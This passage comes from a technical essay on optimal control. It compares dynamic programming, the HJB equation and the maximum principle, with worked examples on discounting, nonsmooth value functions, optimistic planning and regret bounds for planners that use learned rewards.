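To check this against the HJB equation, differentiate:

∂V/∂x = 2(1 − x)/(5 − 2t) and ∂V/∂t = −2(1 − x)²/(5 − 2t)².

The maximum of (∂V/∂x)w − w²/2 is at w = ∂V/∂x and equals (∂V/∂x)²/2 = 2(1 − x)²/(5 − 2t)². Adding ∂V/∂t gives zero. At t = 2 the denominator is 1, so V equals the terminal reward. By the verification theorem, the policy

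u = 2(1 − x)/(5 − 2t)

is optimal from every position at every time. From x = 0 at time 0 it gives a speed of 0.4, which stays constant along the way.

Suppose a gust blows the point from 0.4 back to 0 at t = 1. The plan keeps the speed at 0.4, so the point finishes at 0.4 and the reward over the second half is 0.56. The policy raises the speed to 2/3, so the point finishes at 2/3 and the reward is 0.67, the highest still possible.

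With the learned reward, whose target is at 2, the same calculation gives a value of 1 − (2 − x)²/(5 − 2t) and the policy u = 2(2 − x)/(5 − 2t). The verification theorem also applies to this policy. If a gust blows the point from 0.8 back to 0 at t = 1, the policy speeds up to 4/3 and finishes at 4/3, and its true return over the second half is 0. The fixed plan does not respond to the gust, so it finishes at 0.8, with a true return of 0.64 over the same period. If the gust were equally large but forwards, the policy would have the higher true return. Feedback corrects for disturbances to the state, but it does so by moving the point towards the target in the reward it was given, even if that target is wrong.

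### Discounting and value iteration

With an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, a planner can start from any bounded guess V and repeatedly apply the *Bellman operator* B:

(BV)(x) = max over w in U of [r(x, w) + γV(F(x, w))].

This procedure is *value iteration*. It works because B shrinks the largest gap between any two functions. Suppose V and W differ by at most δ at every state. For each action, r + γV is then at most γδ above r + γW. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this, so BV is at most γδ above BW. The same holds with V and W exchanged. Therefore

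max over x of |(BV)(x) − (BW)(x)| ≤ γ · max over x of |V(x) − W(x)|.

An operator with this property is a *contraction*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, which here is the value function. After n sweeps through the states, the largest error is at most γⁿ times the initial one. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and 459 when γ = 0.99. The argument also works for random outcomes, because averaging can't increase the largest gap.

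Bellman suggested starting from the value of a policy instead of an arbitrary guess. Each sweep then raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged at every state, so the estimates approach the value function from below.

### When discounting makes a planner miss its goal

The discount factor simplifies the mathematics but changes the objective. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and a goal at 5. Each action moves the robot one position left or right, except that moving left at 0 leaves it where it is. An action taken at position x costs x + 1, and costs stop once the robot reaches the goal. Without discounting, a robot at 0 should walk to the goal, because walking costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 in total, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever.

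With discounting, the total cost of staying at 0 is 1/(1 − γ), and the total cost of walking to the goal is 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9 these are 10 and about 11.4, so the optimal policy at 0 is to stay there forever. From position 1 the robot goes back to 0, but from position 2 it walks to the goal. A robot starting at 0 reaches the goal only if γ is above about 0.916.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a goal is reachable but some policy can also run in a cycle, there are positive costs and a discount factor for which the optimal policy under discounting never reaches the goal. Value iteration still converges in such cases, but to the value function of the wrong objective.

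Raising γ towards 1 makes this less likely, but it slows the guaranteed convergence, and how high γ must be to prevent the problem depends on the costs. Georgiev and colleagues prefer to add a termination action that ends the task at the goal with no further cost, which keeps the total finite without discounting. Minimising the average cost per step is another option, but the robot may then settle into a low-cost cycle that avoids the goal. When the system restarts after each success, the designer has to choose a bonus for reaching the goal, and a bonus that is too small or too large can change the optimal route.

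### The reward must add up

The Bellman equation assumes that the reward at each step depends on the current state and action, and that these rewards add up to the return. Many learned scores don't have this form. For example, a person who scores a whole video of a robot may care about the robot's worst moment, or about whether it finished enough of the job.

Suppose a robot arrives at a workbench having completed 0 or 1 parts, with equal probability. It can then make one more part for certain, or try a method that yields two parts half the time and none the other half. The score is 1 if the total reaches 2, and 0 otherwise. The robot should choose the certain option if it has one part done and the uncertain method if it has none, which gives an average score of 0.75. A policy based only on the robot being at the workbench must treat both cases alike, so its average score is 0.5 whichever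 option it selects, even at random.

The remedy is to include the running total in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total the *stock*. With discounting, they update it by c₍t+1₎ = (c₍t₎ + r₍t+1₎)/γ, which keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. Their method then tracks the whole probability distribution of the return instead of only its average, and can optimise objectives such as the average return in the worst few percent of cases. In the video game Pong, they used the stock to make a single trained agent aim for different final scores. They also show that the method cannot optimise some objectives, even with the larger state.

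Some ways of summarizing rewards other than summing them also have Bellman equations. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives one for any summary that can be computed backwards, one reward at a time. For the discounted maximum, the update is max(r, γm), where r is the current reward and m is the discounted maximum of the later rewards. Computing the mean this way requires tracking two numbers, a sum and a count. If the update multiplies the gap between any two candidate values by at most a constant below 1, the equation for a given policy has a unique solution.

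Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Suppose the choice is between one more reward of 4 and three more rewards of 3. The first option has the higher mean. But if a reward of 0 comes before the choice, the overall means are 2 and 2.25, so the second option is better. The principle of optimality fails here because the best continuation depends on what came before. Tang and colleagues' equation for optimal policies assumes that one policy is best from every state, but no such policy exists in this example.

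The choice of summary also affects behaviour in ways designers may not expect. In a simulated moon landing, Tang and colleagues trained an agent on the sum of the rewards minus their variance. The agent stayed in the air until the episode ended. Landing produces a large positive reward and crashing produces a large negative one, so both increase the variance.

If a score can depend on the entire trajectory in an arbitrary way, the state must contain the entire trajectory. A chatbot's reward model, for example, gives one score to a complete answer. A planner can treat this score as a terminal reward only if the state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 fragments.

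### The curse of dimensionality

Physical systems have the same difficulty with fewer variables. To compute V for a continuous state, a planner can divide the range of each variable into a grid. With spacing Δx and n variables, the number of grid points is of order (Δx)⁻ⁿ, which grows exponentially with n. Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality*. The table assumes 100 grid points per variable and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

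| State variables | Example | Grid points | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position and velocity of a car on a straight road | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| 6 | Position and velocity of a drone in three dimensions | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 20 | Angle and speed of each joint in a ten-jointed arm | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²³ years |

Storing the drone's grid takes 8 terabytes at eight bytes per value. Even with only ten points per variable, the arm's grid has 10²⁰ points, and one sweep takes about 3,000 years.

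Refining the grid also takes much more computation. According to Caillau and colleagues, standard explicit schemes for the HJB equation converge to the right solution only if the time step shrinks along with the grid spacing. Halving both multiplies the work by 8 for two variables, by 128 for six and by about 2 million for 20. When there are few variables, a coarse grid can still be useful because it shows the general shape of the best trajectories and can rule out plans that are only locally optimal. The shooting method can then compute the chosen trajectory accurately.

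One important class of problems escapes the curse. Suppose the dynamics are linear, x' = Ax + Bu, and the running reward is −(xᵀQx + uᵀSu)/2, with a quadratic terminal reward as well. Richards tries a quadratic value function, V = −xᵀP(t)x/2, and the HJB equation reduces to an ordinary differential equation for the matrix P, called the Riccati equation:

P' = PBS⁻¹BᵀP − AᵀP − PA − Q.

The best policy is u = −S⁻¹BᵀPx. For 20 state variables, P has 210 distinct entries, so a laptop can solve the equation almost instantly. The running example belongs to this class if x measures the distance from the target. In that case, P' = P² and P(2) = 2, so P = 2/(5 − 2t).

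Recht (2026), in *Maximum Principles*, says that outside this class and small discrete problems, dynamic programming is "effectively not implementable". Engineers therefore look for a tractable problem close enough to the one they care about. A quadratic reward chosen for this reason is already a proxy, even though nobody fitted it to data. A reward fitted with a neural network may describe the designers' wishes better, but it is generally not quadratic, which puts the problem outside the tractable class.

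### Approximating the value function

*Approximate dynamic programming* replaces the table of values with a function with far fewer parameters, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible at a sample of states. Most deep reinforcement learning that estimates values works this way. The approximation makes large problems feasible, but the verification theorem and the contraction argument do not automatically apply to it.

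The verification theorem needs the HJB equation to hold exactly at every state, but a network satisfies it only approximately, and only near the states in its training data. The contraction can fail even in a problem with two states, A and B, where every step leads to B and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. Suppose the approximation has a single weight w and assigns the value w to A and 2w to B. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator gives both states a new value of 1.8w. No weight fits both exactly, and least squares gives a new weight of 1.08w. The weight therefore grows by 8% with every sweep and is ten times as large after 30, although w = 0 would be exactly right. The Bellman operator reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.8w, but the fit raises it to 2.16w. Fitting mostly at B, where the system spends nearly all its time, would make the weight shrink, but training samples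 don't always match the states the policy visits.

If the approximation is accurate everywhere, the resulting policy is still good. When the error is at most ε at every state, the action that looks best can be worse than the best action by at most 2γε, because the approximation may overrate the first by γε and underrate the second by γε. This loss can occur at every step, so the total is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε when γ = 0.99. However, the bound depends on the largest error over all states, and testing a network on sampled states estimates only its average error there.

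Errors in the value estimates also tend to favour the wrong actions, even when the reward is exactly right. If ten actions are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. Taking the maximum selects the action whose value is most overestimated, and the Bellman update passes the inflated value on to earlier states.

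Even without a neural network, learning by trial and error can leave some states with the wrong values. *Q-learning* stores a value for every pair of state and action, and updates each pair only when the system visits it. Georgiev and colleagues compared it with value iteration on small mazes. In one maze, exploring the map and then running value iteration took 0.06 seconds. Q-learning took 0.62 seconds to find all the right values when it explored on 90% of its moves. When it always took the action that looked best, it found the right value for the starting position in 0.17 seconds, but in 100 runs it never found the right values for the whole maze. A robot that follows the resulting policy does well from the starting position, but may do poorly if something pushes it off its usual route. When the robot moved as commanded only 99% of the time, Q-learning no longer found the right values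 for the whole maze, even after 10,000 attempts at the task.

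## Smoothness and global optimality: where the two methods agree and part

Where the value function V is smooth, its gradient along an optimal trajectory equals the costate, so the maximum principle and dynamic programming compute the same marginal values of the state. But many value functions have kinks, even when the dynamics and the reward are smooth. The gradient doesn't exist at a kink, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about which plans are good.

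### The costate as the gradient of V

Take a best trajectory x\*(t) with actions u\*(t), and suppose V has continuous second derivatives. At a fixed time t, consider the following function of the state:

G(x) = ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u\*(t)) + r(x, u\*(t)).

By the HJB equation G is never positive, since the maximum over all actions is zero and u\*(t) is just one of the actions. At x\*(t) the action u\*(t) attains the maximum, so G is zero there. G therefore has a maximum at x\*(t), and its gradient vanishes:

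∂(∇V)/∂t + (∇²V)f + ∇V·∂f/∂x + ∂r/∂x = 0.

The first two terms sum to the rate at which ∇V changes along the trajectory. If we define p(t) = ∇V(x\*(t), t), the equation becomes the costate equation, p' = −p·∂f/∂x − ∂r/∂x. The end condition holds because V equals g at time T, and the maximum condition comes from the maximum in the HJB equation.

In the running example, ∂V/∂x = 2(1 − x)/(5 − 2t). The best trajectory from 0 is x = 0.4t, so 1 − x = (5 − 2t)/5 and the gradient is 0.4 throughout, the same as the costate. The time derivative ∂V/∂t is −0.08 along the trajectory, which equals −H, since H is 0.08.

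The costate gives no information away from the trajectory. After the gust blows the point back to 0 at t = 1, the gradient of the value function is 2/3, but the costate of the original plan is still 0.4. The two methods also agree when the learned reward has its target at 2, so comparing them can reveal a calculation error but not a wrong target.

Caillau and colleagues call the smoothness assumption behind this result unrealistically strong. Chen and Lü (2021), in *Relationships Between the Maximum Principle and Dynamic Programming for Infinite Dimensional Stochastic*, date the first work on the connection between the two methods to the early 1960s. Outside special cases, the connection remained a formal calculation for more than two decades because most value functions aren't smooth enough.

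### A reward with a kink

Replace the terminal reward of the running example by |x(2)|, so that the point earns more the further it ends from 0 in either direction. The penalty on movement stays the same. From x = 0, moving at a constant speed u gives a return of 2|u| − u². The plans that end at 2 and −2 both earn 1, and doing nothing earns 0. From any other position the point should move away from 0 at speed 1, so

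V(x, t) = |x| + 1 − t/2.

At time 0 the value function is |x| + 1, which has a kink at x = 0. Its slope is 1 on the right and −1 on the left, and these slopes are also the costates of the two best plans.

At the kink, the costate gives the effect of a small push on the return if the planner keeps the same actions, while V assumes that the planner chooses again. Suppose the planner has chosen to go to 2 and a push moves the point to −0.01 at the start. If the planner carries on with the same actions, the point ends at 1.99 and the return falls to 0.99, as the costate of 1 predicts. But V(−0.01, 0) is 1.01, because the planner could now do better by going to −2.01.

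V still has a kink at 0 after the reward is smoothed. With the terminal reward √(x² + 0.01), which has derivatives of every order, there are still two equally good plans from 0, now ending at about 2.00 and −2.00 with a return of 1.0025. The slopes of V on either side of 0 are about 0.999 and −0.999. Doing nothing satisfies the original maximum principle with p = 0, although its return is only 0.1.

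This reward also makes the result of shooting depend on the first guess for p(0). Newton's method finds the plan that goes right when it starts from p(0) = 1. When it starts from 0.1, it overshoots and finds the plan that goes left, and when it starts from 0.01, it converges to doing nothing.

### Generalised gradients

When the terminal reward itself has a kink, the maximum principle needs a replacement for the end condition p(T) = ∇g(x(T)). Francis Clarke's *generalised gradient* provides one. *Sensitivity relations for the Mayer problem with differential inclusions* (Cannarsa, Frankowska and Scarinci, 2014) defines it for a Lipschitz function, meaning one whose slopes are bounded, as the set of all limits of ordinary gradients at nearby points where these exist, together with every weighted average of those limits. For |x| at 0 the limits are −1 and 1, so the generalised gradient is the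 whole interval from −1 to 1. Where a function is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the ordinary gradient.

In Clarke's version of the maximum principle, p(T) must belong to the generalised gradient of g at x(T). The two best plans satisfy this condition with p = 1 and p = −1. Doing nothing also satisfies it, with p = 0, because 0 lies in the interval and u = 0 maximises H = −u²/2. So a plan can satisfy this weaker condition even though it earns nothing and any small movement would improve it.

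The relation between p and V also has a version for kinks. A *sensitivity relation* says that the costate belongs to the generalised gradient of V along the trajectory. Clarke and Richard Vinter proved that every best trajectory in a broad class of problems has a costate for which

p(t) belongs to ∂ₓV(x\*(t), t) at almost every t,

where ∂ₓV is the generalised gradient with respect to the state. Vinter (1988), in *New results on the relationship between dynamic programming and the maximum principle*, then added the time derivative: the pair (−H, p) belongs to the generalised gradient of V in time and state together. When several costates fit the same plan, which can happen if g has kinks, some may satisfy these relations and others not.

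Doing nothing satisfies the relation for the state alone, because 0 lies between −1 and 1, but it fails the relation that includes time. V falls by 1/2 per unit of time at x = 0, so the relation requires −H = −1/2, but doing nothing gives H = 0. The two best plans satisfy the relation, with H = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Under a slightly stricter definition, the relation that includes time is enough to prove that a plan is optimal. Cannarsa and colleagues use one-sided gradients for this. In the signs used here, a *subgradient* of V is the slope of a linear function that touches V at the point and stays below it nearby, up to an error much smaller than the distance. Suppose (−H, p) is such a subgradient and the plan's action maximises H. Comparing V shortly before and shortly after time t shows that, wherever V has a rate of change along the trajectory, this rate must be

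−H + p·f = −r.

The remaining value therefore falls by exactly the reward that the plan collects. This test requires knowing V near the trajectory, so a planner that has computed only one extremal can't use it.

A different condition uses only the terminal reward, g. Cannarsa and colleagues show, for suitably curved sets of velocities, that a best plan must satisfy the maximum principle with *every* subgradient of g as its final costate, not just one. They use subgradients for which the error shrinks with the square of the distance. When the dynamics are smooth, the result holds because each such subgradient is the gradient, at the plan's end point, of a smooth function that touches g from below there. Replacing g with that function can't raise the reward at any nearby end point, so the plan is still at least locally best and the ordinary maximum principle applies. Doing nothing fails this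 condition because 0.5 is also a subgradient of |x| at 0, and with p = 0.5 the best action is 0.5 instead of 0.

Cannarsa and colleagues also show that, under further conditions, each nonzero limit of the gradients of V at points approaching a kink belongs to at least one best trajectory, and different limits belong to different trajectories. In the example, the limits 1 and −1 belong to the plans that go right and left. The values between 1 and −1 come from averaging these limits and belong to no best plan.

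If the action affects the size of random disturbances, a second costate is needed. A random step of 0.1 up or down lowers the average of 1 − (1 − x)² by 0.01, although the average position is unchanged, so the planner has to account for the curvature of V as well as its slope. Chen and Lü relate this second costate to generalised second derivatives of V. *Relationship between maximum principle and dynamic programming principle for recursive optimal control* (Hu, Liu and Tang, 2025) proves a similar connection without requiring a convex set of actions. *Relationships Between the Maximum Principle and Dynamic Programming for Infinite Dimensional Non-Markovian* (Lü and Gao, 2025) extends the theory to systems with random coefficients.

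### Picking the right solution of the HJB equation

The HJB equation has trouble with kinks too. For the reward |x(2)| it is

∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂x)²/2 = 0, with V(x, 2) = |x|.

The value function satisfies this everywhere except at x = 0, where it has no derivative. One might therefore require the equation to hold only where the derivatives exist, but then other functions qualify as well. One of them is

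W(x, t) = max(|x| + 1 − t/2, 9 − 4.5t − 3|x|).

At time 2, W equals |x|. Where the second expression is larger, the slope is 3 or −3 and the time derivative is −4.5, so the equation holds there too. Yet W(0, 0) = 9, and no plan starting there earns more than 1. Checking the equation at randomly chosen states and times would almost certainly miss the kinks, and so reveal no error in W.

*Viscosity solutions*, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in the early 1980s, exclude functions like W by testing the equation at the kinks. The idea is to use the derivatives of a smooth function φ that touches the candidate at a point. In the signs used here, there are two conditions:

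- if φ touches from above, then ∂φ/∂t + H⁰(x, ∇φ) ≥ 0;
- if φ touches from below, then ∂φ/∂t + H⁰(x, ∇φ) ≤ 0.

H⁰ is again the maximised Hamiltonian. The first condition ensures that some action can achieve the value given by the candidate, and the second ensures that no action can achieve more.

W has a sharp peak at x = 0, and the function 9 − 4.5t touches it from above there. This function has slope 0 in x and time derivative −4.5, so the first condition would require −4.5 ≥ 0, which is false. Along the peak, W falls by 4.5 per unit of time, and no action collects enough reward to account for the fall. V has a sharp valley at x = 0, so no smooth function can touch it from above there. A smooth function that touches it from below has a slope a between −1 and 1 and a time derivative of −1/2. The second condition becomes a²/2 ≤ 1/2, which holds for every such a.

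Caillau and colleagues state a theorem that V is the unique viscosity solution of the HJB equation if the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics and rewards are continuous, Lipschitz in the state on bounded regions, and limited in their growth. The theorem doesn't require V to have derivatives everywhere or a best plan to exist.

Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis showed that a numerical scheme on a grid converges to the viscosity solution if it meets three conditions, which Caillau and colleagues summarise. The scheme must approximate the equation correctly as the grid becomes finer, its values must stay bounded, and it must be *monotone*, meaning that raising the values it starts from never lowers the values it computes. Applying the Bellman equation on a grid with linear interpolation between grid points is monotone, because a maximum and a weighted average with positive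 weights both preserve order.

### The assumptions compared

The table sets the methods side by side. "Lipschitz" means Lipschitz on bounded regions, and the entries omit technical conditions on growth and measurability.

| Method | Dynamics and reward | Actions | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum principle | continuous derivatives in the state | any set, in continuous time | conditions that a best plan must meet |
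| Maximum principle with generalised gradients | kinks allowed in the reward and, in some versions, the dynamics | any set, in continuous time | weaker conditions on a best plan |
| Bellman equation in discrete time | no derivatives needed | any set that the planner can search completely | a best action in every state |
| HJB with the verification theorem | a smooth solution must exist | some action must attain the maximum | a best action in every state |
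| HJB with viscosity solutions | Lipschitz in the state | closed and bounded set | the correct value in every state |
| Optimistic planning | Lipschitz in state and action, with known bounds | closed and bounded, preferably few dimensions | a nearly best plan from one starting state |

For some problems the first row needs only one more ingredient, because concavity turns its conditions into a proof of global optimality.

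Versions of the maximum principle differ in how much smoothness they need. *Pontryagin maximum principle for non-smooth state-constrained control problems over Wasserstein spaces* (Urrea and Treumún, 2026) covers the control of a whole population, described by a probability distribution. It allows kinks in the costs and constraints but keeps the dynamics differentiable, because the costate comes from linearising the motion. *A variant of nonsmooth maximum principle for state constrained problems* (2013) instead applies generalised gradients to a combination of the dynamics and the running cost. The costate equation then becomes an inclusion, in which the costate's derivative p' can take any value in a set, so one trajectory can have many costates. Both results apply to plans that may be only locally best.

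Hard constraints can give V jumps as well as kinks. A boat in a current stronger than its engine may reach a harbour in minutes from one position but never from a position slightly downstream. Caillau and colleagues handle constraints by adding a variable z, a target return. For each plan they take the larger of the shortfall below z and the worst constraint violation, then minimise this over all plans. The minimum is Lipschitz even where V jumps, but computing it requires z as an extra state variable. Under the convexity condition that also guarantees a best plan, V is the largest z for which this minimum is at most zero.

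### Learned rewards with kinks and steep slopes

Many neural networks apply the function max(0, z) to weighted sums of their inputs. A reward fitted with such a network is Lipschitz but has many kinks, where it isn't differentiable. It therefore meets the assumptions of viscosity theory and of Clarke's version of the maximum principle, but not those of the original version. The kinks also affect planners that follow gradients.

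A network can represent |x| exactly as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Software for training networks usually sets the derivative of max(0, z) at z = 0 to zero. Gradient ascent that starts from the plan of doing nothing, at speed zero, therefore computes a gradient of zero and stops there, at a local minimum of the return. It would find one of the two best plans from any other starting speed between −2 and 2.

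A kink that points upwards causes the opposite problem, because optimization moves the plan towards it. Suppose the terminal reward is −|x(2) − 1|. The best plan moves at speed 0.5 and ends exactly on the kink, where the costate is 0.5. But the slope of the reward on either side of the kink is 1 or −1, so backpropagation never produces a costate of 0.5. For a plan with constant speed u, the computed gradient per unit of time is 1 − u below the best speed and −1 − u above it, so it jumps from 0.5 to −1.5 without passing through zero. With steps of a tenth of the gradient, the speed keeps oscillating between about 0.35 and 0.55. Shrinking the steps over time fixes this, but a stopping rule that waits for a small gradient would never trigger.

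Networks built from smooth functions satisfy the assumptions of the original theorem, but a smooth function can still bend sharply. The slope of √(x² + 0.01) changes from −0.89 to 0.89 between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2. A costate computed inside that interval describes the reward correctly at one point and very badly a short distance away. The assumptions only require the derivatives to exist and don't limit how fast they change, and small ripples in a learned reward can change its derivatives a great deal.

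Dynamic programming is less sensitive to this because it compares values instead of slopes, but its grid or approximation must still be fine enough to resolve the bends.

### Text and other discrete actions

A chatbot acts by choosing one token at a time. Tokens are discrete, so the reward has no derivative with respect to the action. Needle variations, which change the action for an arbitrarily short time, can't be used either, because a text has no step shorter than one token.

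The failure of the maximum condition in discrete time misled some early researchers. Bourdin and Trélat's *Pontryagin Maximum Principle for finite dimensional nonlinear optimal control problems on time* (2013) points out that some early papers on the discrete-time principle were mathematically incorrect, and *The Discrete-Time Geometric Maximum Principle* (2017) cites several counterexamples.

Bourdin and Trélat prove a theorem for systems that mix continuous and discrete time. While time runs continuously, an optimal plan satisfies the full maximum condition. Where time jumps, it satisfies a weaker condition, which compares an action with other allowed actions only along directions in which they lie arbitrarily close to it. *A discrete-time Pontryagin maximum principle under rate constraints* (2023) similarly finds that, at an optimal action, H does not increase locally along directions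 into the allowed set. When the actions are word fragments, no such directions exist because each fragment is isolated from the others. Every text therefore satisfies the weaker condition, so it can't be used to rule out bad ones.

Convexity restores the full condition. *Integrals of Motion for Discrete-Time Optimal Control Problems* notes that the discrete principle needs such an assumption, while the continuous one doesn't. The simplest form requires that, for any two actions, some single action leads to the state halfway between their next states and earns at least the average of their rewards. Weaker forms, such as *directional convexity*, also suffice. When the states are texts, however, there is no state halfway between one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no".

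A planner can create the missing mixtures by choosing probabilities for the fragments and treating the probability distribution over texts as the state. The costate then has one entry for every possible text, so it is as large as the table of values in dynamic programming.

The Bellman equation does not require derivatives or convexity. Suppose an answer consists of two words, each "heads" or "tails". The reward is 1 for two heads, 2 for two tails and 0 otherwise. Changing either word of "heads heads" lowers the reward to 0, so a search that changes one word at a time stops there. Dynamic programming gives the first word "heads" a value of 1 and the first word "tails" a value of 2, so it chooses "tails tails". Long answers have too many possible texts to compute these values exactly, so the planner has to estimate them.

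### A boat and an obstacle

Caillau and colleagues show how a grid can guide shooting on Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a boat must cross a current in the least time. Their boat starts at (0, 0) in a canal of width 1 and heads for (20, 1). It moves at speed 1 relative to the water, and the current along the canal has speed 3 + 0.2y(1 − y), so it is slightly faster in the middle. An elliptical obstacle, 4 units long and 0.2 wide, lies across the route that would otherwise be fastest. The objective includes a small penalty that rises steeply near the obstacle.

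Shooting has to find two initial costates and the travel time. Depending on the starting guess, it converges to one of two routes, with times of about 4.98 and 4.99. Both satisfy the maximum principle, so a planner has to compare their times to find that the slower one is only a local optimum, and it can't do that if it runs shooting only once.

To choose between them, Caillau and colleagues solve the HJB equation on a grid and use the gradient of the value function as the starting guess for shooting. With a grid of 500 by 100 points, they report that the gradient of the minimum time at the start is (−0.24585, −0.09163), and that shooting from this guess converges to the global solution, the faster route, in very few iterations. The reward here is minus the travel time, so the costate is (0.24585, 0.09163). Starting one unit further along the canal would save about a quarter of a unit of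 time.

We can also use these numbers to check the connection between the two methods. H must be zero because the arrival time is free. Without the small penalty, H at the start is the length of the costate plus 3 times its first component, minus 1, which is 0.26237 + 0.73755 − 1 = −0.00008. The gradient from dynamic programming therefore satisfies the condition on the costate almost exactly.

In the boat problem, the wrong guess adds only about 0.2% to the travel time. The loss is this small because of the particular canal, not because of shooting. In the example with |x(2)|, the wrong extremal loses the whole return.

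The grid solution isn't accurate enough to replace shooting. The boat's path looked accurate, but the steering angle oscillated because different angles can lead to nearly the same position. Caillau and colleagues prove that the paths converge, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the actions do.

They repeated the combination on their rocket problem with only 20 grid points per variable. After rescaling, the initial costate was (3.945, 0.148, 0.052), against (3.945, 0.150, 0.054) from shooting. The estimated flight time was about 14% too short, at 0.175 instead of 0.202. Shooting still converged from this guess, after 43 iterations.

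### Optimistic planning

*Optimistic planning* needs no grid over states. It searches over sequences of actions instead, and still finds a globally best plan in the limit. Caillau and colleagues describe the method for a horizon cut into N steps:

1. Start with one box that contains every plan, with an interval of allowed actions for each step.
2. Compute the return of the plan at the centre of each box. Using known bounds on the slopes of the dynamics and rewards, add the most that any other plan in the box could gain.
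3. Select the box with the highest resulting upper bound and split one of its intervals into equal parts, choosing the interval whose division tightens the bound most.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out, then return the best plan tried.

The method is "optimistic" because it always searches the box that could still contain the best plan. At every stage, the best possible return lies between the highest return found and the highest upper bound, so the gap between them is the most return the planner could still be missing.

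In the example with |x(2)|, suppose the planner chooses one constant speed between −2 and 2. The return 2|u| − u² changes by at most 2 per unit of speed. The first box covers the whole range. Doing nothing, at its centre, returns 0, so the box has an upper bound of 4. Splitting it into thirds gives the outer two boxes an upper bound of 2.22 and the middle one 1.33. The planner therefore splits the outer boxes next and finds that speeds of about 0.89 and −0.89 return 0.988. By then no box has an upper bound above 1.44. When the planner later splits the middle box, the part around 0 has an upper bound of 0.44. This is less than the return already found, so the planner can rule that part out and, unlike shooting, can't get stuck at doing nothing.

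Caillau and colleagues tested the approach on a boat that had to reach a target at a fixed time with little fuel while avoiding two obstacles. They used a version that splits several boxes at once, with 40 time steps and a budget of 3,200. The planned routes from three starting points all reached the target and avoided the obstacles.

The amount of computation depends on the number of action variables and time steps, not on the number of state variables, but it can still be very large. Dividing every interval into thirds takes 40 splits along a single branch, and splitting every box this way would produce 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, boxes. The method is practical when the upper bounds eliminate most of the boxes early.

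Caillau and colleagues consider the approach well suited to dynamics and costs from learned models, but the slope bounds then become the difficulty. If the planner uses a bound that is too small, it may discard the box that contains the best plan. If the learned reward is steep, the planner can discard few boxes even with a correct bound. Had the slope bound in the example been 20 instead of 2, the box around 0 would have had to be ten times narrower before the planner could discard it.

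When actions are discrete, the planner can use unfinished sequences instead of boxes and compute an upper bound on the reward that any completion of each sequence could earn. If a chatbot's reward model scores only complete answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, that bound is 1 for every unfinished answer. Without better information, such as an estimate of V, the planner can't rule out any unfinished answer until it finds a complete one that scores 1.

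## Reward errors that are small everywhere

If the learned reward is within 0.01 of the true reward for every state and action, a planner that finds the global optimum of the learned reward provably loses little true return. A planner that relies on the maximum principle alone has no such guarantee, because the principle uses the slope of the reward, which can be very wrong even when the reward's value is almost right everywhere.

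### The regret bound

Let π\* be the truly best behaviour and π the one the planner chose. Either can be a plan or a policy. J is the true return and Ĵ the return under the learned reward. Adding and subtracting the learned returns gives

J(π\*) − J(π) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The left-hand side is the regret. The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward underestimates the best behaviour, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. If π is a global optimum of the learned reward, the middle bracket can't be positive. The regret is then at most the reward error accumulated by the best behaviour plus the error accumulated by the chosen one.

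In the running example with the learned target at 2, the best plan has a true return of 0.8 but a learned return of −0.6, so the first bracket is 1.4. The chosen plan has a learned return of 0.2 and a true return of 0, so the last bracket is 0.2. The middle bracket is −0.8, and the three add up to the regret of 0.8. The bound drops the middle bracket, so it is 1.6.

Measuring the error only along the planner's own behaviour leaves out the first bracket. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses such a measure, defining a policy's misalignment as the average gap between the two rewards where the policy goes. The plan that ends at 1.5 has no gap, because the two rewards agree there, yet its regret is 0.61.

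Now let e be the uniform error, the largest gap between the two rewards anywhere. With only a terminal reward, each return is off by at most e, so the regret is at most 2e. With a discounted reward, the errors add up to at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most

2e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100, so a loss of 2 may be tolerable. But if all sensible policies have returns within 2 of each other, the bound doesn't help predict which one the planner will pick.

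The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a robot must choose one of two workshops and stay there permanently. The true rewards are 0.51 per step in one and 0.49 in the other. A learned reward of 0.50 in both is off by 0.01, but the planner may pick the worse workshop and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

An error that is the same everywhere adds no regret here, because the first and last brackets cancel. Learning a reward from comparisons leaves an additive constant undetermined, and the bound is tightest with the constant that makes e smallest. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance, EPIC, that ignores a broader class of changes that never affect which policy is best. EPIC also gives an upper bound on regret. It can't give a lower bound in general, because where all policies earn the same return, even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

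### Any global optimiser will do

The proof doesn't depend on how the planner found π, so the bound holds for a policy from value iteration, a plan from a complete search, or an extremal that Arrow's theorem shows is globally optimal under the learned reward.

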